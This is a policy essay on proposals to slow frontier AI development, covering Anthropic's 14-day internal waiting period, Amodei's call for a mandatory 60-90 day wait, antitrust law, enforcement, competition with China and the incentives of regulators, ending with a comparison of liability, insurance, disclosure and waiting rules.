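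Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new frontier model in capability research is a voluntary version of this rule. The wait starts when training ends, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, and safety research is exempt. The wait is meant to give people time to study a model before it helps build its successor, and Amodei calls it an experiment that may grow longer, according to Constantin (2026), *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. The direct effect is slower research, since the rule doesn't forbid selling the model.

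Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. In September he had argued that an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Using the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, by only about four months. A 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers carry on with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. These results come from one forecasting model, but they suggest that the rule's main benefit would be time to examine each new system, rather than a long general slowdown.

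That also limits how much users lose. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, notes that people could keep using existing models even if companies stopped building more powerful ones. Users would lose more if a delayed model could do something no existing model can, such as finding a treatment for a fatal disease, so a good rule would allow limited access for such uses.

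### Why companies can't simply agree to wait

A company may delay its own models, but an agreement with rivals to do so could be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, but they condemn price fixing and agreements to limit output without weighing the benefits. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide, warns that a court could treat a joint slowdown as a limit on output, in which case a safety motive would be unlikely to save it. The Supreme Court rejected a safety defence in 1978, when a society of engineers argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work.

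Holland & Knight thinks that companies would face less antitrust risk if they paid for safety research jointly but each set its own timetable. This arrangement would do little to slow the race. Congress could create an antitrust exemption for agreements to delay. It could also impose the delay itself, since companies that merely obey a statute haven't made an agreement with one another. Amodei has asked for government mediation or antitrust waivers.

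Sacks replied that Anthropic and OpenAI are the frontier and need nobody's permission to slow down. The law does let either company wait alone, but a company that does so still loses ground to the others. Google is also a serious competitor, and it released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November 2026, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic had said in June that it would support a pause only if well-funded frontier developers in several countries stopped under the same conditions (Fortune, 2026).

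Even a lawful agreement needs a way to detect cheating. Under a rule like Anthropic's, a company could describe capability research as safety research, or keep making small improvements to an old model and never declare a new one. An embedded evaluator could check which model each research job had used, but only with access to the company's records. In an open letter printed in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to pace AI development, which they said don't yet exist.

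A limit on computing power would be easier to check, because inspectors can count chips and measure electricity. Johnson reports that Amodei is open to such limits but prefers to block the training or release of a model until its safeguards are ready, because a company could then shorten the delay by improving its safety. However, someone would have to judge whether the safeguards are ready, which is harder than measuring computing power.

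### Who would gain from a speed limit?

Critics suspect that Anthropic wants rules that would hold back its competitors. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that only large, established companies could afford to comply. The objection is sound for fixed costs. A $20 million annual compliance cost would be 4% of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year, but only 0.03% of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. SB 53 reduces this problem by reserving its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

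If a waiting period applies only to models that advance the frontier, the leader loses time while the companies behind it catch up. An incumbent would benefit more from rules that relied on friendly evaluators. The American Conservative notes that METR has received money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. These ties are a good reason for the government, rather than Anthropic, to choose who enforces a law on Anthropic's rivals, though they don't show that METR's findings are biased.

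Il Foglio distinguishes between promises that bind only the company making them and demands that also bind its competitors. Anthropic spends money and gives up secrecy when it admits evaluators, which is evidence of sincerity. Its call for common limits doesn't provide such evidence, because a company trying to protect its lead might ask for the same thing. But a selfish motive doesn't make a rule bad, so the public still has to judge whether the rule would reduce the danger.

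Foreign competition is a more serious objection to waiting before research than to waiting before a sale. A country can make foreign companies follow the same release rules if they want to sell there, but it can't inspect their research at home. If Gould and Bostock are right and China doesn't slow down, a 60-day rule would use up between a sixth and a third of an American lead of six to 12 months, which Amodei considers the usual maximum. The 14-day rule would use up about 4% to 8%.

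An international agreement would avoid this problem, but neither the US nor the Chinese government has shown much interest in one. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold China back. Amodei would combine waiting periods with restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. That could protect the US lead but might also make Chinese cooperation less likely.

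### A regulator that never says yes

According to HotAir's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), Amodei also wants the government to be able to block both the release and the internal use of a model that poses an unacceptable risk, under a defined procedure. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, objected that Amodei says nothing about how to control the officials who would hold this power. Officials get more blame for wrongly approving something than for wrongly delaying it, so refusing or asking for more data is often the safest choice for their careers.

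People who warn that regulation can delay a technology usually cite American nuclear power. In 2012 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved the construction of new reactors for the first time since 1978. Regulation contributed to that gap, but high costs and weak demand had also discouraged electricity companies from applying.

A waiting period that ends automatically protects developers from a regulator that never decides. But approval by default is dangerous when an overworked office runs out of time, as the offshore drilling agency showed. Amodei would let a qualified agency extend the 60 to 90 day wait, but repeated extensions could become an indefinite ban unless the law limited them. The law could require the agency to publish a specific safety reason for each extension and give the company a right to a quick appeal.

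Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, are unsure whether slowing AI research would do more good than harm, partly because a government might do it badly. They would prepare now but act only if automated research crossed a defined danger threshold. Their criteria include targeting only serious and irreversible harms, sparing the AI that people already use, and not putting careful companies at a disadvantage. A threshold would limit the drawbacks if the danger never appeared, but it would work only if the government could detect the crossing in time.

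### Who pays, and how good is the evidence?

| Rule | Effect on the company's calculation | Who bears the cost | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | Raises its share of the harm, up to its assets | The company, and victims for whatever it can't pay | Economic theory, with the main AI cases undecided |
| Compulsory insurance | Charges for the risk before the release | Developers, and customers through higher prices | Mixed results in other industries |
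| Disclosure and whistleblower protection | Makes a rushed review easier to discover | Developers, mostly in staff time | Pollution audits in Gujarat, where accuracy mattered most when penalties followed |
| Common waiting period | Reduces the business and the lead lost to rivals | Every developer covered, and users who wait | Models of AI races and AI progress |

Disclosure is cheap and has the best evidence behind it, but in Gujarat it worked only where serious penalties were likely. Fines worth eight minutes of revenue are not serious penalties, so disclosure needs to be backed by liability or the power to withdraw a model. Fault-based liability is also easier to justify while the evidence is limited, because it costs careful companies little beyond legal fees.

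A waiting period is harder to justify on theory alone, because it delays safe models as well as dangerous ones. Anthropic's 14-day experiment could provide some of the missing evidence. If the company published what its staff learned about each model during those 14 days, including whether they learned anything new in the last few, Congress could better choose between 14 days and 90.
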